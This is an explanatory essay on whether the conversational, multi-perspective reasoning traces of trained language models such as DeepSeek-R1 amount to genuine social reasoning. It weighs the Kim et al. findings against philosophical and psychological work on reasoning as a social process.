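# Whether the multi-perspective reasoning that training produces in language models is genuine reasoning

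## What does it mean to say that a model reasons from several perspectives?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it gives an answer. This working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, often reads more like a discussion than a proof. It contains questions followed by answers, objections to the preceding line, and "we" where "I" would do. It is disputed whether training has led these models to a social form of reasoning, in which several points of view are tested against each other inside a single system, or whether the models have only picked up the style of human discussion from their training text.

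Countdown, a puzzle often used to test language models, gives a small example of reasoning from several perspectives. The solver must combine a few given numbers using basic arithmetic, with each number used only once, to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on puzzles of this kind, rewarding only correct answers and correct layout. At step 40 of training, the model listed combinations in a way they call "mechanical, enumerative". By step 120, they find two personas in the model's reasoning trace, which refer to themselves as "we". The trace includes the lines "Again no luck" and "Maybe we can try using negative numbers".

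A longer trace in the same paper shows what a remark about negative numbers can be worth. The numbers there are 46, 54, 52 and 77, and the target is 75. Early on, the trace notes that 52 minus 77 is negative, "which might not help", and passes on to 77 minus 52, which is 25, and to a hunt for a 3 to multiply it by. There is no 3. Many attempts later comes the thought of using all four numbers "in a more complex way", and with it the solution: 46 + 54 is 100, 52 − 77 is −25, and the two add up to 75. The step that the trace had waved away was the one that solved the puzzle. (This trace comes from a different model, and the researchers were artificially strengthening one of its internal features at the time, a technique called steering. It is good evidence of what such text looks like, and none at all of how common it is.)

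### How a model comes to write such a trace

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given all the text so far, the network computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program draws one of them, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the result. If x is the prompt and y₁, y₂, …, yₙ are the tokens of the trace and the answer, the probability of the whole output is the product of the probabilities of its steps:

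p(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The same network, with the same parameters, writes every word of the trace, including both sides of any argument in it. In multi-agent debate, by contrast, several model instances exchange arguments before reaching one answer. Each line of the trace also becomes input for all the lines after it and for the answer, so a remark like "Again no luck" both comments on the search and changes the probabilities of what the model writes next.

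In pre-training, the first stage, developers run the network over a vast body of text, most of it written by humans, and adjust the parameters to make the token that actually came next more probable. The result is a base model, which continues any text it is given in a way that fits. Its training text includes a great deal of human conversation.

Reinforcement learning then turns a base model into a reasoning model. The model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and an algorithm changes the parameters so that attempts which scored better than expected become more likely. In the Countdown experiment the score was

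R = 0.9 × A + 0.1 × F

where A is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not, and F is 1 if the output has its reasoning and its answer in the required places. A correct and well-formed attempt earns 1, a wrong but well-formed one 0.1. Kim and colleagues used batches of 128 puzzles with four attempts at each, so the model had made roughly 20,000 attempts by step 40 and 60,000 by step 120. Nothing in the formula refers to how the trace reads. Pages of nonsense that happened to end in a valid equation would earn full marks. But if phrases like "wait, that can't be right" turn up more often in attempts that end well, the algorithm will make those phrases more frequent, and nobody needs to have planned it.

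The model in this experiment, Qwen-2.5-3B, has about three billion parameters. DeepSeek-R1, the best-known model in the paper, has 671 billion. Its developer, DeepSeek, also used reinforcement learning to make it reason.

### From a trace to a theory of reasoning

James Evans and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who co-wrote the paper, soon drew a much larger conclusion with the theorist Benjamin Bratton. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (March 2026), the three wrote that models are "rediscovering, through optimization pressure alone" what epistemology and cognitive science had long suggested, that "robust reasoning is a social process", even when a single mind does it alone. Optimisation here means the training just described, in which a system is repeatedly adjusted to raise a score. The essay also appeared in *Science*, where it reached readers far outside machine learning.

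Evans and colleagues immediately qualify this claim. They write that the exact nature of the behaviour is still "to be further discovered (and invented)", and they expect a good deal of research on which parts of it belong to social reasoning in general and which are specific to models trained this way. This leaves open what exactly the models have rediscovered. The rest of the essay is less guarded. It answers the question of what happens inside a seemingly single reasoning model with "A community conversation, as it turns out", and says that the conversational structure "causally" accounts for the models' advantage on hard problems. The research paper behind the essay is more careful about this causal claim, saying that the social structure of the reasoning "might not be epiphenomenal", that is, might not be a by-product with no effect on the result.

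Kim and colleagues use "society of thought" for a reasoning trace that simulates a social exchange among several perspectives and so widens the range of ideas considered. They decline to say whether such a trace is "discourse among simulated human groups or a computational mind's simulation of such discourse". They add that one mind and a simulated group may not be clearly distinct, because some theories of cognition hold that an individual human mind develops by simulating exchanges with others.

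In September 2022, a pseudonymous writer called janus argued on the forum LessWrong that language models are best viewed as "simulators". On this view, a system that has learned to continue any text can write any character's lines, and it need not be any of those characters. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 444*, took the two personas at step 120 as support for this view. They fit it well, but one persona or seven would have fitted it equally well, so the trace is only weak support. The view also leaves open whether a simulated character is just a tone of voice or a fairly detailed model of how a certain kind of person thinks.

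### Four questions in one word

When someone asks whether this is genuine reasoning from several perspectives, the word "genuine" runs together four questions:

1. Does the behaviour occur in the traces of reasoning models, and more than it does in other models' text?
2. Does it improve the answers?
3. Is there more than one perspective in the trace?
4. Is what the model does reasoning at all?

Evans and colleagues answer yes to all of these questions in a single sentence. "Rediscovering" implies that the behaviour exists, "robust" that it helps, "social" that it involves more than one party, and "reasoning" that it is genuine. But the answer can be yes to some of these questions and no to others, and evidence for one answer is often not evidence for the next.

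Kim and colleagues measured how often four conversational behaviours occur by having a second language model count them in each trace: question and answer, perspective shift, conflict of perspectives ("No, actually..."), and reconciliation ("So perhaps both are true if..."). They report far more of these behaviours in reasoning models than in comparable models without reasoning training. However, their definition of a perspective shift is broad, covering "a transition to a different idea, viewpoint, assumption, or approach". Someone working alone who gives up on multiplication and tries division has shifted perspective in this sense. A high count therefore shows that traces often change direction and contradict earlier steps, but not how many viewpoints they contain.

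The usefulness of a piece of reasoning also does not settle how many perspectives it contains. A pupil whose teacher has drilled her to write "but is that right?" under every line of her working will catch mistakes, but she has no second view of the problem. A playwright can look up the answer first and then write a quarrel between two chemists who see a reaction quite differently throughout. The scene contains two perspectives, but he did not use them to find the answer.

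Here, a perspective is a distinguishable viewpoint in the trace, with its own approach, claims or manner. It need not be a separate agent. The surface wording of a trace is a poor guide to how many perspectives it contains. The "we" at step 120 is weak evidence of several perspectives, because mathematicians write "we" when they work alone, and so do language models. One of the traces that Kim and colleagues made as an example of single-voice reasoning contains the words "we can express m and n as 8a and 8b". The long trace about the target of 75 uses "I" nearly throughout, even though "wait" and "another idea" repeatedly interrupt it.

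The paper also describes the two personas at step 120 somewhat inconsistently. In the main text, they are a methodical problem-solver and an exploratory one who works by trial and error, with reflection between them on whether the puzzle can be solved at all. In the figure caption, one persona works by trial and error and the other reflects on whether the puzzle can be solved. Both are reasonable ways to divide a short passage that has no speaker labels, which suggests that the boundaries between voices come partly from the reader, though the passage may still contain distinct voices.

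The number of perspectives in a trace does not show whether the model is reasoning. People can reason well from a single viewpoint, and five parties can exchange remarks that have no bearing on what they conclude. One natural requirement is that the trace be faithful, meaning that the considerations it sets out are the ones that determined the answer. Some would require more than that, and others less, since people too can reach a sound conclusion and then explain poorly how they got there.

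### Three readings of the same trace

Even if everyone accepted the counts and agreed that the conversational text helps, at least three accounts of what happens inside the model would still fit the evidence.

The interpretation that assumes the least is that the model has learned useful patterns of speech. "Wait" tends to precede a check and "another idea" tends to precede a new approach, and models that produce these phrases at the right moments solve more puzzles. On this interpretation, the likeness to a conversation between people of different temperaments is superficial, because there is no speaker, real or simulated, behind the phrases. The phrases could still contribute a great deal to solving the puzzles, although people sometimes use this interpretation to dismiss the behaviour.

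A much richer possibility is that training has produced internal representations of distinct reasoners, such as one that proposes ideas and one that finds fault with them, and that these become active in turn during the reasoning trace. Their interaction would then deserve to be called an exchange of ideas. Evans and colleagues need this reading, or one close to it, if "a community conversation" is to be more than a figure of speech.

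The model may instead have several lines of thought without having separate reasoners who hold them. On this reading, it forms several hypotheses and strategies internally but can output only one token at a time. In the puzzle with the target of 75, the sum of 100 and the difference of −25 might both be present in the network's activity for a while before the model writes about either. Merging such candidates into one text produces breaks, reversals and second thoughts that happen to look like people taking turns.

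Kim and colleagues leave open a narrower question, whether the model's reasoning is a simulated group or one mind's simulation of a group. Both options assume that the model simulates a discussion. Neither is correct if the model has only learned useful phrases, or if its hypotheses only look like a discussion when written out.

The three readings predict the same text, so counting more phrases will not decide among them, but they differ in what they predict about activity inside the network. If there are distinct reasoners, some pattern in that activity should identify which one is speaking and recur when that reasoner speaks again, and changing the pattern should change what the reasoner proposes as well as its tone. If hypotheses merge into text, a researcher should be able to find a hypothesis in the network's activity before the sentence that introduces it. The speech-pattern reading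 requires neither, only that the phrases come at useful moments and that the text after them responds to them.

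## Is good reasoning social even when one person does it alone?

Evans and colleagues do not offer the social view of reasoning as their own discovery. For "decades of cognitive science" they refer to *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), by the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber. For the idea that reasoning stays social "within a single mind" they refer to George Herbert Mead, an American philosopher who died in 1931. All three thought that reasoning was social, but they meant different things by it, and so did the older writers whom people usually name beside them. At least three claims go under the same words:

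- The origin thesis: people came to reason because they had to deal with one another. This can be a claim about the evolution of the species, about the history of a practice such as mathematical proof, or about how a child grows up.
- The benefit thesis: people reason better when they exchange arguments than when they do not.
- The nature thesis: reasoning consists in answering possible challengers, so that a thinker with nobody to answer, real or imagined, would not be reasoning at all.

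None of these claims follows from the others. Writing began in Mesopotamia as a way of keeping accounts, but much of what people write now, such as love letters, has nothing to do with accounting. Coffee helps many people reason, but it is neither the origin of reasoning nor part of what reasoning is. A defence in court consists in answering a charge, but a lawyer may still draft it best alone.

### Thought as a conversation with oneself

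The nature thesis is the oldest. In Plato's *Theaetetus*, Socrates describes thinking as a conversation that the soul has with itself, though he adds that he does not know this to be so. The soul asks questions and answers them, says yes and then no, and its judgement is what it says once it stops wavering. In the *Sophist*, another speaker goes further and says that thought and speech are the same thing, except that thought makes no sound. Neither passage discusses how souls came to think this way or whether two souls do better than one. Because the same soul asks and answers, both sides of the conversation know the same things, and they need not differ in outlook. A reasoning trace containing the question "Does 25 times 3 help?" and the answer "No" would therefore qualify as such a conversation.

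The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky proposed an origin for thinking in each child rather than in the species. Small children talk aloud to themselves while they play. In *Thought and Language* (1934), Vygotsky argued that this talk becomes the silent inner speech of adults. Jean Piaget had thought it was immature speech that disappears as children learn to consider their listeners. To test his own view, Vygotsky put obstacles in children's way, such as removing the pencil a child needed for a drawing. The children's talk to themselves almost doubled, and much of it was planning. One child, for example, decided to use the red pencil and wet it to make it darker. When he placed children among others who could not understand them, they talked to themselves much less, as if they had half believed that they had an audience.

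Vygotsky also held that inner speech becomes abbreviated as it matures, until little more than the predicate remains. A practised adult would therefore need less of the outward form of a conversation than a child does. The small model that Kim and colleagues trained on Countdown changed in the opposite direction, first writing bare lists of sums and later writing in two voices. The comparison is loose, since a trace is written text and inner speech is not, but anyone who cites Vygotsky in support of conversational traces should take this difference into account.

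In *Mind, Self, and Society* (1934), compiled from his students' notes, Mead argued that a child learns to evoke in itself the response that its gestures evoke in others, and that thinking is this exchange of gestures carried on internally. In his example, a baseball player on first base must have in mind what everyone else on the field is about to do in order to play at all. Mead called the standpoint of the whole team, or of a whole community, the "generalized other". Because this is a single composite standpoint, his account supports the idea of one inner critic who speaks for everybody, but gives little support to the idea of a methodical persona and an exploratory persona who take turns.

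Kim and colleagues also cite Charles Cooley's "looking-glass self" and Mikhail Bakhtin's "dialogic self". Cooley described how we picture ourselves by imagining how we look to others, which has more to do with pride and shame than with inference. Bakhtin is more relevant. In *Problems of Dostoevsky's Poetics* (1929, revised in 1963), he argued that Dostoevsky gave his characters viewpoints that the author never merges into his own, and that an idea is alive only in contact with other people's ideas. This is the strongest form of the nature thesis, because it requires the voices really to differ. But his evidence is a reading of novels, and no one in this older tradition compared people who reason in dialogue with people who do not.

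### Mercier and Sperber's argument

*Why do humans reason?* (Mercier and Sperber, 2011) sets out a theory that joins the origin thesis to the benefit thesis and makes predictions that psychologists can test. Inference, in this theory, is any process that produces new beliefs from old ones, and most of it is unconscious. The theory defines reasoning more narrowly, as inference in which a person has in mind the grounds for the conclusion as well as the conclusion itself. Mercier and Sperber ask what biological function reasoning has, meaning which of its effects explains why it evolved and persisted. They allow that it may have several uses, as feet serve for both running and walking, and look for the one to which it is best adapted.

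Mercier and Sperber think reasoning evolved so that people could make arguments and judge the arguments of others. They argue that communication is useful to listeners but exposes them to error and deceit, and that listeners would stop listening if they lost more than they gained. Listeners therefore give more trust to speakers who seem competent and well-meaning, and check what they hear against what they already believe. Mercier and Sperber call this "epistemic vigilance". It protects listeners, but it also blocks true and useful messages when they don't trust the speaker enough. The speaker can then try to persuade them by finding premises they already accept and showing that it would be less coherent to keep those premises and reject the claim than to accept it.

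If so, we should expect people to make arguments differently from how they judge them. A speaker who wants to convince someone has no use for arguments on the other side, so people would mostly find reasons for what they already think. Psychologists have widely documented this tendency, called confirmation bias or "myside bias". Speakers could also put little effort into their first arguments, because if the listener objects, the objection shows what needs repair. Listeners would need to be more careful, because a bad argument that gets past them leaves them with a false belief. A person who thinks alone about a favourite opinion has nobody to object, so they would pile up weak reasons for it and grow more confident.

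Some of the older evidence fits this well. When researchers asked people to defend a view on a topic such as the causes of failure at school, few anticipated counterarguments, and teachers of critical thinking considered this a serious defect. But when other researchers asked mock jurors for a verdict and then showed them a different one, nearly all could find arguments against that other verdict. It seems that people can find counterarguments but rarely look for ones against their own views.

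Mercier and Sperber think that people usually reach a conclusion by intuition and find the reasons afterwards. Sinan Dogramaci (2020), in *What is the Function of Reasoning?*, suggests calling these "advertised" reasons, meaning considerations that we present as good ones whether or not they influenced us. If people normally reason this way, a model's trace that does not report what determined the answer falls short of an ideal that people usually miss too, which is awkward for anyone who wants to hold models to a human standard.

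Dogramaci's main purpose is to attack the origin thesis for relying on the myside bias, and he questions how that bias would have benefited the speaker. The bias helps me persuade you only of what I already believe, not of whatever suits me. If we have the same evidence and disagree, I am as likely to be the irrational one as you are, so pressing my view on you does me no good on average. If I know that I have evidence you lack, I should simply share it, which requires no bias. If I have better evidence without knowing it, a habit of always defending my view will make me argue just as hard when my evidence is worse. Mercier, who read a draft, replied that both sides might do best to start by assuming they are right and let listeners sort the true from the false. Dogramaci was not persuaded that this is efficient.

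Mercier and Sperber argue that good reasoning is social. They imagine two engineers, Ella and Dick, who must choose between a suspension bridge and a cantilever bridge. If each makes the case for one design and then listens critically to the other, each has to find only half of the arguments. Dogramaci answers that few everyday questions are as hard as bridge design, and that when we miss good reasons, the cause is usually myside bias, our tendency to find reasons for what we already believe. This seems right, and it casts some doubt on Mercier and Sperber's account of why the bias evolved. It does not challenge the finding that people have the bias, or that they judge other people's arguments more strictly than their own. The example also has a limit that matters for language models. Ella and Dick save work because there are two of them, so a single thinker who argues for each design in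 turn saves nothing and has to find all the arguments.

Other critics accept more of the evolutionary account. Kim Sterelny, a philosopher of biology, finds it well argued apart from details, but he disagrees with Mercier and Sperber's picture of reason as a module, one specialised mechanism among many. Catarina Dutilh Novaes, in *The enduring enigma of reason*, also doubts that reason is a module, and she questions whether the myside bias is an adaptation. The psychologist Jonathan Evans (2011), in *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing* (a different Evans from the one who writes about models), grants that reasoning may have evolved for argument. He thinks people then also came to use it to reflect and weigh consequences, much as feathers first kept animals warm and later served for flight. If he is right, knowing that reasoning evolved for argument might reveal little about how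 well a person reasons alone today.

### What a group adds

The most striking evidence for the benefit thesis comes from a puzzle that Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. People see four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show, for example, A, K, 4 and 7. People are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. Most choose the A, or the A and the 4. The right answer is the A and the 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 4 could break it.

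David Moshman and Molly Geil, in *Collaborative Reasoning* (1998), gave the puzzle to 143 undergraduates, of whom 32 worked alone and the rest in 20 groups of five or six. Nine percent of those who worked alone got it right, compared with 75% of the groups. (Mercier and Sperber give the group figure as 80%.) Evans and colleagues support the claim that robust reasoning is a social process by citing an earlier paper that Moshman wrote with Bridget Franks, *Development of the Concept of Inferential Validity* (1986), about how children come to understand what makes an argument valid. They do not cite the 1998 experiment.

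A group has more chances than an individual to include somebody who sees the answer, so the comparison needs a baseline. If each person solves the puzzle alone with probability p, the chance that at least one member of a group of n would do so is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 0.09, the formula gives 38% for a group of five and 43% for a group of six. If the groups had only adopted the right answer whenever one member had it, about 40% of them should have succeeded, but 75% did. This suggests that the discussion itself contributed a good deal. The baseline is uncertain, though, because 9% of 32 people is only three people. If the true rate for individuals were 20%, the formula would give 67% and 74%, close to the 75% observed.

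Later studies found the same pattern with smaller differences. In Maciejovsky and Budescu's *Collective Induction Without Cooperation?* (2007), 9% of individuals and 50% of groups solved the puzzle, and in a 2016 study by Mercier and colleagues, 20% and 63% did. Transcripts show that most participants gave up their first answer only when someone had thoroughly convinced them it was wrong, which Mercier and Sperber take as evidence that they were not just deferring to the cleverest member. The group also could not easily have known whom to follow, since intelligence correlates at only 0.33 with success on this puzzle. Mercier and Sperber also think extra effort is an unlikely explanation, because people generally do not try harder in groups and paying individuals for correct answers does not help much. On some problems, a group reaches the right answer although none of its members had it at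 the start, because several of them were each partly right.

Group discussion helps on problems whose answer can be demonstrated to someone who doubts it, but groups have a very mixed record on other kinds of task. For discussion to help, the members must also disagree. When a group that already agrees has to discuss the matter anyway, everybody adds reasons for the shared view, nobody examines them, and the group ends up more extreme than it began.

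Even on logical problems, the advantage of groups is uneven. In *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning*, Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso asked 239 Argentinian undergraduates to judge syllogisms, either alone or in groups. The groups did better overall, but not significantly better on the invalid syllogisms. This result fits poorly with the theory, which predicts that listeners are good at catching bad arguments. The groups may have lacked a clear advantage there because nobody in them defended the other side.

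Mercier and Sperber (2019) write that humans argue well but are bad at thinking about argument in the abstract, and that they consistently underestimate how efficient exchanging arguments is. They offer this as part of the reason the picture of the solitary thinker has lasted so long.

### One's own argument under another name

The group experiments cannot separate the value of other people from the value of their information. A cleverer design keeps the argument fixed and changes only who seems to have made it. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) gave 237 people five syllogisms online. For each, the participants chose one of five answers and wrote a reason. They then saw each problem again, with their earlier answer next to another person's answer and argument, and could change their minds. On one problem, the researchers presented the participant's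 own answer and argument as the other person's, and replaced the participant's earlier answer with one he or she had never given. The replacement was the right answer for those who had been wrong, and the most common wrong answer for those who had been right.

Afterwards, 53% said they had noticed something. Of the others, who mistook their own argument for someone else's, 56% rejected it. They rejected 66% of the arguments for wrong answers and 41% of those for right answers. The share of correct answers in this group rose from 41% to 62%.

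In a second experiment, 174 people gave a quick, intuitive answer, then wrote a reason for it and could revise it. Writing the reason had almost no effect. Among the 86 participants who would later miss the switch, 67 kept their first answer to the problem that would be switched, and they gave up right answers about as often as wrong ones (24% and 20%). Participants as a whole, including those who would notice the switch, also changed few of their wrong intuitive answers, though Trouche and colleagues give the share as 17% in their results and 5% in their discussion. When the 86 saw their own arguments presented as a stranger's, they rejected 58% of them, again rejecting arguments for wrong answers clearly more often (69%) than arguments for right ones (43%).

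The people who missed the switch were more likely to reject bad arguments than good ones. Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, a magazine report with the same title as the paper, offers the sceptical reading that they were not paying attention, but careless people should reject good and bad arguments equally often. They were weaker at the task, however, since people who had answered correctly noticed the switch more often.

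The headline figure has a more serious weakness. In this design, participants who rejected the stranger's argument kept the answer labelled as their own. Someone who was merely loyal to whatever they believed they had said would do this every time, so the 56% rejection rate could reflect loyalty as much as strictness. Loyalty cannot explain the difference between 66% and 41%, but that difference still has two possible sources, because the switch also showed the right answer to everyone who had been wrong. Some of them may have recognised the better answer on sight, without finding fault in the argument for the worse one.

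Trouche and colleagues expected people to be more critical of an argument only when they both took it for someone else's and disagreed with its conclusion. They point out that people are also lenient toward strangers' arguments when they like the conclusions. So disagreement may matter more than the presence of another person in making people critical. If so, someone reasoning alone could examine their first answer more critically by taking up a rival answer and looking at the first from that position.

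### Getting the benefit alone

Kim and colleagues need to extend their argument from groups to single minds, and they do so briefly, writing that individuals who simulate several "self-distanced" perspectives can reduce their own biases. Experiments have tested this and found smaller effects than the experiments on groups did.

The simplest way to get a second opinion from yourself is to answer the same question twice. In *Measuring the Crowd Within* (2008), Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked 428 people factual questions with numerical answers, then asked for a second guess, immediately from some and three weeks later from others. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone, even though no one had debated the answers with themselves or anyone else. An immediate second guess brought about a tenth of the gain that another person's guess would have brought,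 and a guess three weeks later brought about a third. The delay presumably helped because people had forgotten their first answer.

Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig tested whether people improve their estimates more by disagreeing with themselves than by simply estimating twice. In *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind* (2009), 101 students estimated the dates of 40 historical events. About half of them then made a second set of estimates with no special instruction. Herzog and Hertwig asked the others to assume that their first estimate was wrong, think of reasons why it might be, consider whether those reasons made it too high or too low, and make another estimate from this new perspective. They call this procedure dialectical bootstrapping. Averaging each person's two estimates improved accuracy by well under 1% with simple repetition and by about 4% with dialectical bootstrapping. Averaging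 with a randomly chosen other person's estimate improved it by about 7%.

Such a gain comes from averaging. Suppose an event took place in 1800, and someone guesses 1760, looks for faults in that guess, and then guesses 1820. The errors are 40 and 20 years, but the average, 1790, is only 10 years out. Had the second guess been 1770, the average would have been 35 years out, no better than the two guesses' average error. Telling people to assume their first guess is wrong makes the second more likely to land on the other side of the truth. So one person can get more than half the benefit of a second person by deliberately taking an opposing view. But averaging doesn't require the guesser to decide which view is better supported, and it is hard to see how one would average two answers to the Wason puzzle.

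In *Solitary Discourse Is a Productive Activity* (2017), Julia Zavala and Deanna Kuhn gave undergraduates information about two candidates for mayor. Some wrote an essay in favour of one candidate, and others wrote an imaginary discussion between two television commentators who disagreed. The students who wrote the discussion dealt with the question more fully. Their task resembles a model's written trace, because a single writer supplied both voices. The question had no correct answer, so the experiment shows richer thinking but cannot show more accurate thinking.

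Studies of self-distancing have the same limitation, more severely. In *Exploring Solomon's Paradox* (2014), Igor Grossmann and Ethan Kross asked 693 people, across three experiments, to reason about a conflict in a close relationship, such as a partner's infidelity. People reasoned more wisely about a friend's trouble than about their own, but the difference disappeared when they considered their own case as an outsider would. However, the experiments measured wise reasoning by things like whether people admitted the limits of their knowledge and considered other people's perspectives. Telling people to take an outside perspective and then crediting them for considering other perspectives comes close to measuring whether they followed the instruction.

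Some people reason extremely well alone. Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for about seven years, largely in private, and produced most of a proof that had eluded mathematicians for more than three centuries. In 1993 questions from a referee, Nicholas Katz, exposed a gap in the proof, which Wiles closed the following year with the help of a former student, Richard Taylor. Both sides of the dispute can cite this case, because other people caught the error but Wiles had done most of the work largely alone.

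Mercier and Sperber's theory allows that people can reason well alone. They don't deny that reasoning sometimes corrects a person's intuitions, and they mention a "more sophisticated and effortful" strategy in which people look for objections to their own claims to prepare for them. A mathematician who imagines a referee's objections would be doing this. But if bad solitary reasoning confirms the theory because there was no audience, and good solitary reasoning confirms it because the thinker must have imagined one, then no observation of people reasoning alone could count against it. The theory needs an independent way to tell whether someone is imagining an audience, and nobody has a very good one for human thinkers.

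### Helped by dialogue or made of it

All of this evidence concerns what improves reasoning. The best modern argument that dialogue is part of reasoning itself is in Dutilh Novaes's book *The Dialogical Roots of Deduction* (2020), and it covers only deduction. She describes a proof as one side of a game between a Prover, who wants to establish a conclusion, and a Skeptic, who grants the premises and then looks for a counterexample. Take the claim that the square of every even number is even. The Skeptic may propose any even number as a counterexample. The Prover answers all of them at once by writing the number as 2k for some whole number k. Its square is 4k², which equals 2 × 2k² and is therefore even.

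The game accounts for features of deduction that otherwise look odd. The premises need not be true or even believed, because the Skeptic has granted them for the sake of argument. The conclusion must follow in every case, because the Prover loses if the Skeptic finds one counterexample. The steps must be short, because the Skeptic can stop the Prover at any unclear step. Dutilh Novaes traces this form to the public debates of ancient Greece and argues that the Skeptic has since become part of the method. The rules of proof require even a mathematician working alone to write as if she faced the most stubborn opponent possible.

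The historical part of this is an attractive origin thesis about a practice, but it is harder to get from there to the nature thesis. A computer program that checks proofs compares each line with a list of rules, and no one challenges anyone while it runs. One can reply that people chose the rules so that a proof would survive any challenge, but that is again a point about where the rules came from. The fact that no opponent could win can also be described without mentioning an opponent, by saying that every counterexample fails.

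The other difficulty is deciding what counts as "answering a challenger". A short program that solves Countdown by trying every combination and discarding those that miss the target also proposes and rejects. If this makes its search social, the nature thesis is true of nearly everything and hardly worth stating. If the challenger must be somebody with their own view, the thesis is substantial, but a great deal of ordinary calculation no longer counts as reasoning. In *The enigma is not entirely dispelled*, a review of Mercier and Sperber's book, Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford ask a related question about how rationality within one person is connected to rationality defined through the interaction of several people. Logic and probability theory set standards for a single set of beliefs, without reference to a second party.

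### Which thesis a claim about models needs

A claim about models need not depend on the origin thesis. A language model never has to convince a suspicious listener during training, and the phrase "wait, that can't be right" might help it just as much even if our ancestors never had to convince one either.

The claim that models rediscovered social reasoning "through optimization pressure alone" depends on the benefit thesis, since nothing in the reward favours conversation for its own sake. Specifically, a single reasoner must do better when it writes out an exchange of views than when it does not. The large effects in the human literature come instead from groups of people who each brought a separate attempt. *Social Reasoning in Machines* (Pecher, 2026), a master's dissertation, reports gains from debate among language models when the models are sufficiently different from one another,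 but those are also separate reasoners. The human evidence for one person reasoning in two voices consists of modest improvements in guessing dates and fuller or wiser-sounding discussions of questions without an agreed answer.

Mercier and Sperber's theory only partly supports the claim by Evans and colleagues that robust reasoning is a social process "even when it occurs within a single mind". Mercier and Sperber agree that reasoning is social, but in describing their book they write that reason is "not geared to solitary use". On their theory, a lone reasoner should drift towards lazy arguments for the first answer that came to mind. The two positions are compatible only if the inner exchange contains real opposition, strong enough to check a single mind as a dissenting listener checks a speaker.

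If the nature thesis is right and reasoning consists in answering possible challengers, then the proof about even numbers is as social as any quarrel, though it has one voice and contains no hesitation. A model that wrote only such proofs would be reasoning socially without ever writing "wait" or "actually". The thesis therefore can't single out a model's inner dialogue as genuine reasoning, because it counts monologues as social too. Kim and colleagues' argument depends on a contrast between traces that read like conversations and traces that read like monologues, and under the nature thesis that contrast is only one of style.

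## Do trained models show multi-perspective behaviour?

The contrast between traces that read like conversations and those that read like monologues comes from Kim and colleagues, who gave six language models the same 8,262 problems from standard tests of logic, mathematics, science, general knowledge and instruction-following. Two of the models, DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B, were reasoning models. The other four were instruction-tuned models, which have learned to follow requests like a chat assistant but have had no comparable training in reasoning. DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct were the main comparisons because they share base models with R1 and QwQ respectively. The remaining two were Llama models from Meta.

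### How often the behaviours occur

Kim's team had almost 50,000 traces, too many to read by hand, so they used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to count the four conversational behaviours in each one. They also used it to count twelve roles from a scheme that the social psychologist Robert Bales published in 1950 for observing small groups. The team sorted these roles into four groups: asking for information, opinions or suggestions; giving them; positive roles such as agreeing or joking; and negative roles such as disagreeing or showing tension.

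Reasoning models write longer traces, and a longer trace has room for more of everything. To allow for this, the team fitted a regression which, in simplified form, is

Y = β(model) + γ log(length) + μ(problem) + error

Y is 1 if the trace shows the behaviour more than once, and 0 otherwise. Each problem has its own constant μ, so the comparison is between models working on the same problem. β is the difference between two models in the share of traces that show the behaviour, after adjusting for length. The table gives β in percentage points.

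| | DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3 | QwQ-32B against Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | +34.5 | +45.9 |
| Perspective shift | +21.3 | +37.8 |
| Conflict of perspectives | +1.2 (not significant) | +29.3 |
| Reconciliation | +19.1 | +34.4 |
| Asking | +18.9 | +20.0 |
| Giving | −0.9 | −0.8 |
| Positive roles | +27.8 | +31.2 |
| Negative roles | +16.2 | +45.0 |

Most of these differences are large, and chance cannot explain them. The exception is conflict of perspectives in R1. The paper's main text reports this behaviour for QwQ but not for R1. The R1 figure appears only in a supplementary table, as 1.2 points with a 95% interval from −0.3 to 2.7. R1's traces contain many conflicts, about six each on graduate-level science questions, but the regression does not clearly show that R1 is more prone to them than V3 would be in traces of the same length.

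This is awkward because conflict is the behaviour that most resembles an argument, and Mercier and Sperber's theory would require real opposition from a mind reasoning alone. R1 does show more of the negative roles, but that category includes expressions of uncertainty as well as disagreement. The evidence that reasoning models show more internal conflict than their counterparts is therefore strong for QwQ and weak for R1, although R1's reasoning clearly contains more self-questioning and more changes of direction.

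Genre may also explain part of the difference. Instruction-tuned models do not normally write out their reasoning first, so every model was prompted to do so before answering. DeepSeek-V3 wrote something closer to a finished report. Asked to reword the sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire", it wrote one paragraph, largely in the past tense, about the synonyms it had considered and the ones it chose. Its chemistry reasoning has a heading for each step. R1's traces read like rough notes. A chemist's rough notes contain more questions and reversals than the same chemist's published method, though one person wrote both. Controlling for length does not remove this difference in genre.

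Kim and colleagues also report that R1 uses the behaviours more on harder problems. They measured difficulty by asking Gemini to rate each problem from 1 to 7 and by counting how many of the four instruction-tuned models got it wrong. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, R1's traces averaged 6.5 question-and-answer exchanges, 7.1 perspective shifts and 6.6 conflicts. On simple true-or-false logic expressions, they averaged 1.1, 1.5 and 0.5.

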